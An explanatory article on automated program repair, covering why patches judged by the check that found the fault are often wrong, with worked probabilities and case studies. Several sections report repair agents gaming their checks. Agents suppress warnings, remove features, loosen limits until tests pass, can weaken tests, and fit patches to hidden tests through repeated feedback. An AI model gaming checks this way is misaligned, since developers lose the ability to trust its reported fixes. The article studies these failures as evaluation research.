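# Automated code fixes judged by the check that found the problem

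## How a repair agent's fix gets accepted

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. A repair tool takes a program and evidence that it is faulty, and produces a patch, a set of changes to the source code. In current tools, a language model usually writes the patch. The model works as an agent, meaning that it can open and edit files, compile and run the program, and choose its next step based on the output.

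The amount of repair work has grown along with the tools. OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, has found thousands of bugs. Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses AI to look for security flaws, has found thousands more. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) says the backlog far exceeds what developers can sort through.

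Studying every patch by hand takes too long, so most repair tools run checks to decide whether to accept a patch. Often the deciding check is the same one that found the problem. The tool reports a fix when the warning disappears, the test passes, or the program no longer crashes. How much to trust that report depends on which checks ran and how the tool had already used them to produce the patch.

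### What raises the problem

Repair begins with a detector, the check that raised the problem. It is usually a static analyser, a test or a crashing input.

A static analyser examines source code without running it and warns wherever the code matches a known kind of mistake, such as text from a web form flowing into a database query. It can cover code that no test reaches. But a warning only marks a suspicious route through the code. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) points out that the warning need not establish the conditions under which anyone could exploit the flaw.

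A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what a developer expects. Developers collect their tests into suites and run the whole suite when the code changes.

A crashing input is a file or a call that makes the program fail, and it comes with no expected result. When the failure is a security hole, researchers call the input a proof of concept (PoC), though Iranmanesh and colleagues call it a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Programs written in C or C++ can misuse memory without visible signs, so developers often compile them with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to the program. These checks halt the program when it misuses memory and print a report of the error and the chain of function calls that led to it. The report is precise, but it describes only one run on one input.

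### The loop

Kumushi, the repair agent that Wang and colleagues built for memory errors in C and C++, shows the usual course of a repair:

1. The agent receives the sanitizer's report, the PoC and the project's source code.
2. It locates the fault. Kumushi mutates the PoC into a family of other inputs that also crash the program, records which functions run on the way to each crash, combines this with some static analysis, and hands the model the twenty most suspicious functions.
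3. The model browses the code and edits it.
4. A verifier compiles the edited program with the sanitizer, replays the original PoC and runs the project's existing tests.
5. If any of these fails, the verifier returns the error output and the model tries again.
6. The run ends at the first patch that passes everything, or after 150 turns.

Under the stopping rule in step 6, the agent accepts the first passing patch it finds as the fix, rather than looking for more passing patches and choosing the best.

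Other detectors fit into the same loop with small changes. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that repairs static-analysis warnings. After each edit it builds the project, and if the build fails, the compiler's errors go back to the agent. If the build succeeds, it reruns the analyser on the changed code. The target warning must be gone, with no new ones. Finally it runs the tests, and if they all pass, it approves the fix and records it as "plausible", a technical term in this field.

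Repair tools worked this way before language models. GenProg, an early tool, searched through variants of a faulty program, guided by two groups of tests: negative tests, which the faulty program failed, and positive tests, which it already passed and had to keep passing. Later tools derived edits from logical constraints or learned them from past fixes. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the same reliance on tests in tools that use language models. SWE-agent gives a model commands for navigating a repository, editing files and running tests. Agentless locates the fault, repairs it and validates the fix in fixed stages, and generates its own tests when it has no access to the developers'. Tests became the standard for accepting fixes because most projects already have them and people understand them, as Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) state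 in *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent*.

### Three jobs for one check

A check can find the problem, guide the edit, or judge the result. The judge is whatever decides whether the tool accepts a patch, and it may or may not be the check that found the problem.

In Kumushi, a crash triggered by the PoC starts the repair. The model uses the functions that ran before the crash to decide where to look, and it tries something else after each failed replay of the PoC. A replay that no longer crashes then counts towards accepting the patch. The project's existing tests did not find the problem, but they also both guide and judge the repair, because the output of a failing test goes back to the model. By the time the loop stops, the agent may have had many attempts at every check that counts towards acceptance.

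A team can use one check to find a problem and another to judge the fix. For example, an analyser could raise the warning and the agent could rescan any number of times, but the team would decide whether to accept the patch using tests that the agent has never seen or run.

In October 2026, Iranmanesh and colleagues gave the name "oracle-reuse problem" to the common arrangement in which a repair system uses the same piece of evidence to build a patch and to decide that it works. A patch can then be accepted even if it fits only that evidence. In one of their examples, a program lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. The patch rejects the relative path in the reported attack but still accepts an absolute path to the same place, so it would pass a replay of the reported attack. Their own system, P2Patch, keeps the attacks used to guide a repair separate from the attacks used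 to score it.

### Passing and being right

A check judges a result by comparing it with an expected result, whose source is called the oracle. In an ordinary test, the oracle is the value that a developer wrote down. A PoC replay has a much weaker oracle, because it only requires the program to run without a sanitizer error. Wu and colleagues note that another implementation of the same function or a human reviewer can also supply the expected result. They also warn that running more inputs samples more behaviour but doesn't confirm that the expected results are right.

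A plausible patch passes the checks the tool ran on it, whether or not it is right. A correct patch removes the fault and keeps the program's intended behaviour. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits the term "overfitting patch" to Smith and colleagues (2015) and "plausible patch" to Qi and colleagues (2015).

Some researchers define correctness more narrowly. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) counts a plausible patch as correct only if it behaves the same as the developer's own patch. This gives researchers a definite standard, but it assumes that the developer's patch is correct. Wang and colleagues report that even developers who know a codebase well frequently produce a symptom fix, a patch that stops the observed failure but leaves its cause in place.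 Intended behaviour is a better standard, though it is harder to determine.

Ye and colleagues give an example of overfitting. A Java method called countUpper should count the uppercase vowels at even positions in a string, numbering positions from zero. The faulty version visits the right positions but looks for the wrong letters, a mix of upper and lower case. One test exposes the fault because the method returns 0 for "aBCdEf" when the answer should be 1. A patch that corrects the letters passes this test. A patch that corrects the letters but also makes the loop visit every position passes too, because the only uppercase vowel in "aBCdEf" is at an even position. On "AeioOU", the correct patch returns 2 and the overfitting patch returns 3. An agent that has only the original test cannot tell the two patches apart by running it.

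That original test is a reproduction test, which fails on the faulty program and should pass once the fault is fixed. A regression test checks behaviour that the fix should not change. The two tests roughly correspond to the requirements *PatchBench* (2026) sets for a security patch, which must eliminate the vulnerability and preserve the program's intended behaviour on regular inputs.

Differential testing instead runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their behavior, using one version's results as the expected results for the other. Any difference still needs interpreting, because two sound patches may return different outputs that are both permissible, as Wu and colleagues observe.

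### A crash in PHP's range()

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug for which a patch passed every check in the usual loop but was still wrong. The bug was in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, whose built-in function range() returns a list of values from a start to an end. For example, range(0, 12) gives the whole numbers from 0 to 12, and range('a', 'i') gives the letters from a to i. The start and end can also be of different types. According to the PHP manual's *range* page, if either is a floating-point number, the result is a sequence of floating-point numbers. So range(9.9, '0'), which takes a number and then text, should return ten numbers, counting down 9.9, 8.9 and so on to 0.9, but it crashed the interpreter instead.

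The function gives each argument a numeric type code, which is 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either code is 6 or more, the function enters the branch that builds lists of characters. A condition inside that branch should send mixed arguments to the numeric branch. It checks whether the two codes add up to less than 12, the total for two strings. But the codes for a floating-point number and an array also add up to 12, so the function stays in the character branch and treats 9.9 as text. This error, called type confusion, makes the program read memory it should not touch.

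Yu and colleagues' explanation that the 7 represents an array is incomplete. The crashing call contains no array, and PHP has rejected arrays in range() with an error since version 8.3. If '0' had been given the ordinary string code, the sum would have been 11 and the condition would have worked. Presumably the function uses 7 as an internal marker for a one-digit string, which could stand for either a number or a character.

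The developer repaired the condition itself:

```
- if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
+ if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

Now a single non-string argument is enough to send the call to the numeric branch, and range(9.9, '0') returns its ten numbers. The automated repair tool left the faulty sum alone and put a guard further down, just before the line that crashed. In outline:

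```
+ if the start argument is not a string:
+     raise an error, "must be a string"
+ if the end argument is not a string:
+     raise an error, "must be a string"
```

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. A tool that judges patches by PoC replay and existing tests would accept both. But with the tool's patch, the valid PHP call range(9.9, '0') stops the script with an error about its first argument. The patch is plausible and overfitting, and it is also a symptom fix.

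A test that the PHP developers wrote when they fixed the bug exposed the problem. The test makes the same call as the PoC, but it checks that the call returns the ten expected numbers, while the PoC replay checks only that nothing crashes. Yu and colleagues gathered 209 vulnerabilities with developer tests of this kind into a benchmark called PVBench. Over 40% of the patches that had passed the usual checks failed the developer tests.

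More regression tests of the old program would probably not have helped. Yu and colleagues describe the tool's patch as rejecting any mixed arguments, but from their listing of the function, it appears to reject only some of them. Mixed arguments whose codes add up to less than 12 go to the numeric branch before reaching the guard. The guard therefore stops only calls that the old program already mishandled, so tests of anything the old program did correctly would still pass. Differential testing against the old program would also miss the problem, because the old program crashes on range(9.9, '0') and gives no result to compare. To learn what that call should return, the judge would have needed the PHP manual, the developer's fixed version, or someone who knew the language.

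## Why repeating the same check adds little evidence

Passing a check is evidence that a patch is right only to the extent that a wrong patch would probably have failed. The repair tool's patch for range() passed its PoC replay and would have passed a hundred more, but the valid call range(9.9, '0') would still have stopped the script.

### What one pass is worth

Take all the patches an agent might submit for a bug. Let c be the share that are correct, and let f be the share of the wrong ones that pass the check anyway. Assume that correct patches always pass. Then a fraction c of all candidates are correct and pass, while a fraction (1 − c)f are wrong and pass, which gives:

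P(correct given pass) = c / (c + (1 − c)f)

Suppose f is 0.2, so the check catches four wrong patches in five. If half the candidates are correct, then out of 1,000 candidates the check passes 500 correct patches and 100 wrong ones, and a passing patch is correct with probability 0.83. If only 2% are correct, it passes 20 correct patches and 196 wrong ones, and the probability is 0.09. The check and its result are the same in both cases. The probabilities differ because of how often the agent fixes this kind of bug correctly, which a passing result doesn't show.

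The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 1/f, which is 5 in this example. Even odds become 5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 5 to 49. Real checks also reject some correct patches, so if a share t of correct patches pass, the multiplier is t/f.

### Adding a second check

A deterministic check gives the same result every time it runs on the same patch. Every wrong patch that passed the first run will pass the second, so the second pass leaves the odds that the patch is correct unchanged. Rerunning helps only if the result varies between runs, for instance because a crash depends on timing. Even then, it removes only the random part of the error, and a test that doesn't exercise the broken behaviour will still pass.

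The value of a different check depends on how often it rejects wrong patches that the first check let through. In the table, f is again 0.2 for each check on its own.

| Second check | Wrong patches that pass both | P(correct), c = 0.5 | P(correct), c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the same check again | 20% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Different check, independent errors | 4% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Different check that passes 80% of the wrong patches the first one missed | 16% | 0.86 | 0.11 |

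The result in the last row can arise even when the two checks have no connection to each other. Suppose three quarters of the wrong patches are so bad that any check catches them, while the remaining quarter are subtle, and any given check misses them 80% of the time. Each check then misses 20% of wrong patches overall. But every wrong patch that the first check misses is subtle, so the second check misses 80% of those.

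Engineers met this problem long before repair agents existed, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the best-known test of the idea, by Knight and Leveson in 1986. Their separately written versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Hatton later found that using several versions could still improve reliability even if they weren't independent. This fits the table, where the correlated check adds some evidence, but much less than its own error rate would suggest.

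Checks can also share an error because they share an assumption. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two computations over a satellite catalogue, written in different programming languages with different data structures. They agreed on seven published counts, but three of those were wrong, including one that was too high by a factor of more than four. Both computations had imported the same constants, which encoded a misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Similarly, if one model writes a patch and a test from the same bug report, both can contain the same misreading.

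*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how often eight language models made the same errors when judging answers to maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar then replaced the single verdict with a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. Acceptance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the multiplier t/f fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, despite nine times as much checking. On a set of hard science questions, however, the same vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting reinforces the verdict that most judges already give, so it helps only where most of them recognise the mistake.

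The evidence from code repair is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) compared model-based verifiers on revisions made by repair agents. With thresholds set so that each verifier covered 75% of the revisions, all three pairs scored shared more errors than they would have if their errors were independent. The error rate of a pair therefore cannot be calculated from the verifiers' individual error rates alone, even when those are low.

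### Drawing patches until one passes

A tool can also generate more patches and keep the first one that passes, instead of adding checks. For a single bug, this doesn't change the formula if the patches are independent and all have the same c and f. The tool discards each patch that fails, and the next one has the same chances as before. Generating more patches makes the tool more likely to return one, but the patch it returns is no more likely to be correct.

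The result is different across several bugs. For example, 1,000 easy bugs might have c = 0.5 and 1,000 hard ones c = 0.02, with f still at 0.2.

| | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, easy bugs | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| One draw, hard bugs | 20 | 196 | 9% |
| **One draw, all bugs** | **520** | **296** | **64%** |
| Unlimited draws, easy bugs | 833 | 167 | 83% |
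| Unlimited draws, hard bugs | 93 | 907 | 9% |
| **Unlimited draws, all bugs** | **926** | **1,074** | **46%** |

For each kind of bug, the share of accepted patches that are correct stays the same. The overall share falls because most hard bugs have no accepted patch after a single draw, while with unlimited draws every hard bug gets one, and it is usually wrong. Going from one draw to unlimited draws nearly doubles the number of correct accepted patches but more than triples the number of wrong ones.

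The number of attempts is therefore also evidence of whether a patch is correct. In this example, a patch accepted on the first attempt is correct 64% of the time, but one accepted on the fifth is correct only 21%, because four failures suggest that the bug is hard. A tool that reports only the passing patch omits this evidence.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They had models write solutions to short programming problems, accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and used a much larger test suite to find the wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, because the models solved the easy problems early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gentle for the Code Llama models,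 and the researchers could not explain the difference.

When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the paper's main comparison, even with free computing. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing attempts are, the weak model cannot match that accuracy through resampling, however many attempts it makes.

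Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck maths solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing solution. Of the passing solutions, 28% were wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight.

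Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems when each problem leaves the queue once the verifier accepts an answer. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, a verifier that passed 5% of wrong answers accepted wrong answers to most of the hopeless problems, which removed them from the queue. Among 16 independent wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes is 56%, so an error rate that looks harmless for one patch can become serious in a loop that retries until the check passes.

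Iyengar's measurements show that f depends on the model as well as the check. On the same kind of short programming problems, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted, because a stronger model can make far fewer mistakes even if they are harder to catch. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time and f = 0.015, 88% of its accepted programs are right. If a model is right 90% of the time and f = 0.31, the figure is 97%. A team that changes its model can't assume that its old estimate of f still holds.

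Many passing patches for one bug provide less evidence than the same number of separate confirmations. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on different answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, eight answers carry about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

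### How rare correct patches were in early search spaces

Before language models, many repair tools built patches from templates, for example by adding a condition to an if statement or replacing one variable with another. The set of patches a tool could build was its search space, which researchers could examine directly. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) did this for two tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 defects from eight open-source programs.

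The researchers varied how many program statements the tools could change and which kinds of edit they could make, giving 16 configurations and 1,104 search spaces. For the 24 defects with a correct patch in at least one space, they ran both tools in every configuration, for a total of 768 runs of up to 12 hours each. They recorded every patch that passed the tests and then worked out which were correct.

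In its standard configuration, SPR found 2,558 passing patches for the programs other than PHP, but only 8 were correct, which is more than 300 wrong patches for each correct one. For PHP it found 197, of which 15 were correct, or about 12 wrong patches for each correct one. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's stronger test suite, which had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program's.

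Widening Prophet's search made its results worse. The largest search spaces contained correct patches for 24 defects, up from 19 in the standard ones, but the number of defects for which Prophet's first patch to pass the tests was correct fell from 15 to 6. The extra candidates used up the time limit, and wrong patches that passed the tests often came up before the correct one.

Prophet's 15 successes in the standard configuration also show a way around the problem. Prophet learned from past human fixes which edits were likely to be right and tried those first. This raises c in the formula among the patches tried early, using information that the tests don't contain. Language models do something similar when they propose plausible code instead of working through templates, so the ratios from 2016 don't apply to current agents.

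### When a hidden test stops being hidden

A team can get independent evidence by keeping one test secret from the agent, as long as the agent learns nothing from the test until the patch is final. If the agent submits a patch, receives a "fail", and tries again, the test no longer provides independent evidence, even if the agent never sees its code.

Suppose the hidden test calls a function once and expects one of eight status codes. A useless patch that returns the same code for every input has a one-in-eight chance of passing. If the agent learns only that the patch failed, it can still try the next code, and it is certain to find the expected one by the eighth submission. For this kind of wrong patch, resubmitting raises f from 0.125 to 1.

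Unlike independently drawn patches, for which f stays the same, each new patch here depends on how the earlier ones fared. Real agents rarely work through every answer so mechanically, but they are built to revise code in response to failures. Wu and colleagues conclude that a test no longer counts as unseen validation once its repeated results guide revisions. It can still serve as a regression test, but new held-out evidence requires a new test. The same applies if a developer sees the hidden failure and passes the agent a hint.

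In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had models revise patches against tests available to them, then judged the results with tests withheld from the models. According to Wu and colleagues' account of the figures, the share of wrong patches among those that passed the available tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

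The patches that revision added were wrong much more often than these small increases suggest. With revision, a net 22 more patches per model passed the usable tests, and the number of wrong patches among those accepted grew by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Some of this could be the hard-bug effect, since the bugs left for revision were the ones the models had failed at first. The totals don't show how much came from that effect and how much from fitting the patch to the test.

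### Does undecidability make overfitting inevitable?

Al-Bataineh (2026) argues in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* that overfitting is a theoretical limit that better engineering cannot remove. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains as follows. No single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. This applies even to a property as simple as adding one to the input.

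The argument then runs as follows:

1. A correct patch makes the program meet its specification on every input.
2. Meeting a specification is a non-trivial property of behaviour, so no algorithm can decide it for every program.
3. Every judge of patches is therefore incomplete.
4. Some wrong patches will therefore pass, whatever the tool.

Al-Bataineh exempts programs with finitely many possible inputs, checks up to a fixed bound, and code without loops.

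The first three steps hold, but the fourth does not follow. Rice's theorem rules out a judge that always reaches a verdict and is always right. It allows a judge that accepts a patch only when it has a proof that the patch meets the specification, and rejects all others. Such a judge would reject some correct patches, but its f would be zero if the specification is right. The theorem also concerns one algorithm for all programs, so it doesn't rule out proving a particular patch correct.

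Overfitting can also happen without undecidability, because a finite set of tests leaves other inputs untried. A wrong patch can pass the tests even when the program is simple enough for an algorithm to decide its correctness. One more test, "AeioOU", would have exposed the error in the countUpper patch that visited every position.

Al-Bataineh's own example, a short function that takes an integer, has the same difficulty. The function has two faults. One is a loop for which an automatic termination prover returns "unknown". But the loop depends only on that integer, and if it has the usual 32 bits, a computer could check all 4.3 billion values. The other fault is that the function returns 0 for negative numbers when it should reject them. One of the example's two tests expects that 0, so the test is wrong. Even an algorithm that could decide every property of every program would need someone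 to specify what should happen to negative numbers.

The theorem also gives no error rates. It applied equally to all eight programs in Long and Rinard's experiment, yet the ratio of wrong to correct patches was far lower where the test suite was strong. Al-Bataineh accepts that tools can reduce overfitting, and proposes that they report a risk score equal to the proportion of possible inputs left unverified. But if a function takes text of any length, any finite number of tests covers a negligible proportion of its inputs, so a suite with one test would get practically the same score as a suite with 18,700.

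## Fixing static-analysis warnings and scanning again

When an agent edits code to clear a warning and then reruns the analyser, the same tool that found the problem also checks the fix. Whether a clean second scan shows that the problem is fixed depends on the rule. It does if the developer only wants the code to meet the condition that the analyser tests, but some warnings are signs of a deeper fault that can remain after the warning is gone.

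### How a warning disappears

An analyser parses source code into its parts, such as classes, methods and calls. *Sorald* (Etemadi, Harrand and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule as a predicate, or true-or-false condition, on one type of part. For example, SonarQube, a popular analyser, has a rule about Java threads, which let a program do several things at once. Calling a thread's start() method launches a new thread, while calling run() does the work in the current one, which is rarely what the programmer meant. The rule matches any call to run() on an object of type Thread. More elaborate analysers, such as CodeQL, also trace how data moves between functions, but they too compare the code with a pattern that someone wrote in advance, and they have no information about what the program is for.

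Etemadi and colleagues require two things of a fix: the analyser no longer reports the violation, and the code still does what the developer expects. A rescan tests only the first. A warning can vanish in at least four ways:

- **The edit corrects the fault.** Replacing run() with start() does this for the thread rule.
- **The edit stops the rule from matching but leaves a fault.** CodeQL warns when a Python class adds attributes to its parent class without redefining how to compare two objects. Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, saw revisions that compared the new attributes and ignored the parent's. The class in their example extends Python's dictionary, so two dictionaries with different contents could now count as equal. CodeQL no longer reported a problem.
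- **The edit removes the feature.** An empty function contains nothing for a security rule to match.
- **The edit suppresses the warning.** In SonarQube, a NOSONAR comment silences every rule on its line and leaves the program as it was.

Code that doesn't parse can also pass a scan, because an analyser reports nothing on it. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had to discard such candidates when they reimplemented an earlier repair method for *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*.

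### A false alarm whose recommended fix breaks the program

Suppressing a warning is the right response to a false alarm, as an example in *CodeCureAgent* shows. A class in the Java project Nukkit has a private field, enchantName, that appears unused in the class. The fix in SonarQube's documentation is to delete unused private fields. But the class carries an annotation from Lombok, a library that generates routine Java code during compilation. Lombok generates a constructor with a parameter for each field, and another part of the program calls that constructor to store the name. Deleting the field also removes the parameter, so the call no longer matches the constructor.

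A build would expose the mismatch. But if the agent then deleted the argument from the call as well, the program could compile without the warning and the name would be lost. SonarQube's developers later added an exception for this case to the analyser.

### Three checks in CodeCureAgent

CodeCureAgent first decides whether a warning is worth fixing. One agent reads the rule's documentation and the surrounding code, then judges whether the rule really applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix would leave the program working. A second agent then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. Either way, the result must pass the build, the rescan and the project's tests.

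The researchers ran the system on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects. They picked one warning for each of the 291 rules that the projects broke and drew the other 709 at random. One researcher then inspected the results for the first 291 warnings.

| Agent's decision | Warnings | Passed all checks | Inspected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem: repair | 696 | 665 | 191 | 170 |
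| False alarm: suppress | 304 | 303 | 100 | 81 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **968** | **291** | **251** |

The checks accepted 96.8% of the results, while inspection found 86.3% correct. Some of the 40 incorrect results had failed the checks, so the difference between these percentages only approximates the false discovery rate, which is between 9% and 11% based on the published counts.

Suppressions account for most of the wrong results that passed. Almost every suppression passed, although 19 of the 100 that the researcher inspected had silenced a real problem. The checks could hardly have rejected a suppression, because the comment doesn't affect the build or the tests and is meant to remove the warning from the rescan. In the terms of the previous section, f is close to 1 for a wrong suppression, so a pass adds almost nothing to the agent's own judgement.

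The researchers describe these errors as missed repairs rather than unwanted changes, because the program behaves as before. But the next developer to run the analyser won't see the warning. A suppression can also hide later problems, especially if it covers a whole method or class.

The researchers measured what each check contributed by switching the checks off in stages and counting "false accepts", which are patches that the reduced checks accept but the full set would reject. The system made 9 false accepts without the tests, 123 without the tests or the rescan, and 249 with no checks. The full set makes no false accepts by this definition, even though some patches that passed it turned out to be wrong on inspection.

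The figure of 9 could mean that patches rarely broke anything or that the tests rarely exercised the changed code, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The rescan also looks valuable partly because any remaining warning is, by definition, a reason to reject the patch.

The checks can shape a patch, as they did in one repair that the researchers present as a success. SonarQube had flagged code that unpacked archives without limits, which exposes a program to zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. The agent added limits on file size and compression ratio. Two tests then failed because they exceeded the ratio limit, so the agent raised it until they passed. Because those tests predate the limit, they could show that it was too strict but probably not that it was too loose. The agent can also edit the tests, which let it correct a faulty one in another case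 but could also let it weaken the tests used to judge its patches.

The results provide little evidence about security repairs, because SonarQube classed only 12 of the 1,000 warnings as vulnerabilities. It classed 87.7% as code smells, its term for code that works but is hard to maintain. A single annotator, one of the paper's authors, judged whether the repairs were correct, although the team discussed unclear cases. Only one case was inspected per rule, so a rare rule counts as much as one that produces thousands of warnings. The annotator also judged repairs partly by the rule's own documentation, so the standard was not fully independent of the analyser.

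### Style rules and security rules

Rescanning is nearly enough to confirm a fix for a style warning, because the style rule directly describes the desired result. If a naming rule rejects get_number() and accepts getNumber(), the new name fixes the problem. The remaining risk is that the edit changes what the program does.

Even a simple cleanup can carry that risk. In a Java client for the code-review service Gerrit, SonarQube flagged a public field called _number. CodeCureAgent made the field private, renamed it number, updated the code that used it, and added an annotation that keeps the old name in the data exchanged with the server. Without the annotation, the program could still compile and satisfy the rule, but it would look for the wrong name in the server's replies, and only a test that reads such a reply would detect the error.

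A security rule is different because the pattern it flags represents a possible attack, and removing the pattern may not stop the attack. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that they mainly detect low-level coding mistakes. Only 11.8% of them were claimed to have found at least one exploitable vulnerability. The survey recommends better coverage of problems such as insecure design and misconfiguration.

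Lunghi and colleagues measured how much two common analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, miss. Three language models wrote programs for one set of Python tasks, and 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs, so an agent that cleared every warning would have left more than 94% of them unchanged.

Rescanning is more useful for security rules that call for a simple substitution. One Semgrep rule recommends replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened version. In 99 cases where this rule interrupted DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, the warning led the model to produce a secure, working program 30 times and to break a working one twice. Rules that required restructuring the code often led the two weaker models to break it.

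### Tools that counted vanished warnings as repairs

Etemadi and colleagues built Sorald, which applies a fixed template to violations of ten SonarQube rules. They ran it on 161 Java projects and counted repairs by the drop in violations. Of the 1,307 violations that Sorald could attempt to repair, 852 disappeared. This count covers only the first half of their definition of a fix.

They also ran the projects' tests and found seven cases in which a patch caused failures. They report this as 0.4% of 1,610, but that total includes every combination of the ten rules and 161 projects, even the many in which Sorald had nothing to change. The failure rate among actual patches must be higher.

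In four of the seven cases, the developers had broken the rule on purpose. One project divided one whole number by another to round down. Sorald changed this to a division that keeps the fraction, which satisfied the rule but gave different results. In two other cases, Sorald had fixed a real bug, and the tests failed because they expected the faulty behaviour.

The researchers then submitted 29 pull requests (proposals to change a project's code). Maintainers accepted 17, declined 10 and had not decided on the other two. One maintainer who declined a patch warned that developers might take an automated fix for the only right one and "just approve it as long as the tests are green".

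Wadhwa and colleagues' tool, CORE, uses a language model instead of templates. It generates ten revisions of each flagged file, keeps those that pass the analyser, and has a second model rank them. The researchers asked 15 developers to review 2,397 Python revisions that had passed CodeQL. The developers rejected 1,321 of them, a false discovery rate of 55%. For 133 of the 453 files, they accepted none of the revisions.

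Not every rejected revision was faulty. Reviewers had instructions to reject unnecessary changes, such as renamed variables, and only one person reviewed each revision. The result still shows how much a developer might object to after a clean scan.

For Java, Wadhwa and colleagues compared CORE with Sorald without human review. CORE cleared the warnings from 76.8% of files and Sorald from 78.3%. The CodeCureAgent researchers later tried both tools on their own 1,000 warnings, checking each patch with a build and tests as well as a rescan. CORE produced patches for 926 warnings, and 676 passed. Sorald, which covers few of the rules, produced 55, and 43 passed.

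### Code that passes one security scanner

Researchers have often evaluated tools for generating secure code by running a single analyser on the output. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, tested how reliable such scans are. They compared analysers' results with human-validated labels for 1,080 samples of model-written code, of which 61% were secure.

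Of the samples, 61% were labeled secure. Semgrep classed 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%, but Semgrep's result matched the label on only 65% of samples and CodeQL's on 61%. Calling every sample secure would also have matched the label 61% of the time. From these figures, a clean Semgrep scan raises the probability that a sample is secure from 61% to about 72%, and a clean CodeQL scan raises it to about 64%. The multiplier t/f is therefore about 1.6 for Semgrep and 1.1 for CodeQL.

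*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-examined four techniques that earlier work had judged mainly with one analyser. The researchers ran three analysers and functional tests on the same code, using two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. For one combination of model and technique, CodeQL passed 99% of the programs, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs.

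One of the four techniques, PromSec, is itself a repair loop. It runs Bandit, revises the code and the prompt, and repeats until Bandit finds nothing or the attempts run out. Dai and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model its developers had used:

| Programs that... | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| pass Bandit | 75% | 85% |
| pass all functional tests | 51% | 32% |
| pass the tests and all three analysers | 32% | 24% |

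The loop improved the score from the analyser that guided it, but left fewer programs that both worked and passed every scan. To find out why, the researchers inspected cases from another model in which a technique had made an insecure program pass the scans but stop working. In 92% of PromSec's 63 cases, the vulnerable code was gone. For the other three techniques, the figure ranged from 60% to 75%.

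*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap on a smaller benchmark. Of PromSec's programs, 98.5% passed CodeQL, but only 13.3% passed tests of both function and security, and 60% didn't work at all. The comparison has no results for the model without PromSec, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the loop caused. At least one figure must also be wrong, because the paper reports that 15.5% of the programs passed the tests and every analyser, which is more than the 13.3% that passed the tests alone.

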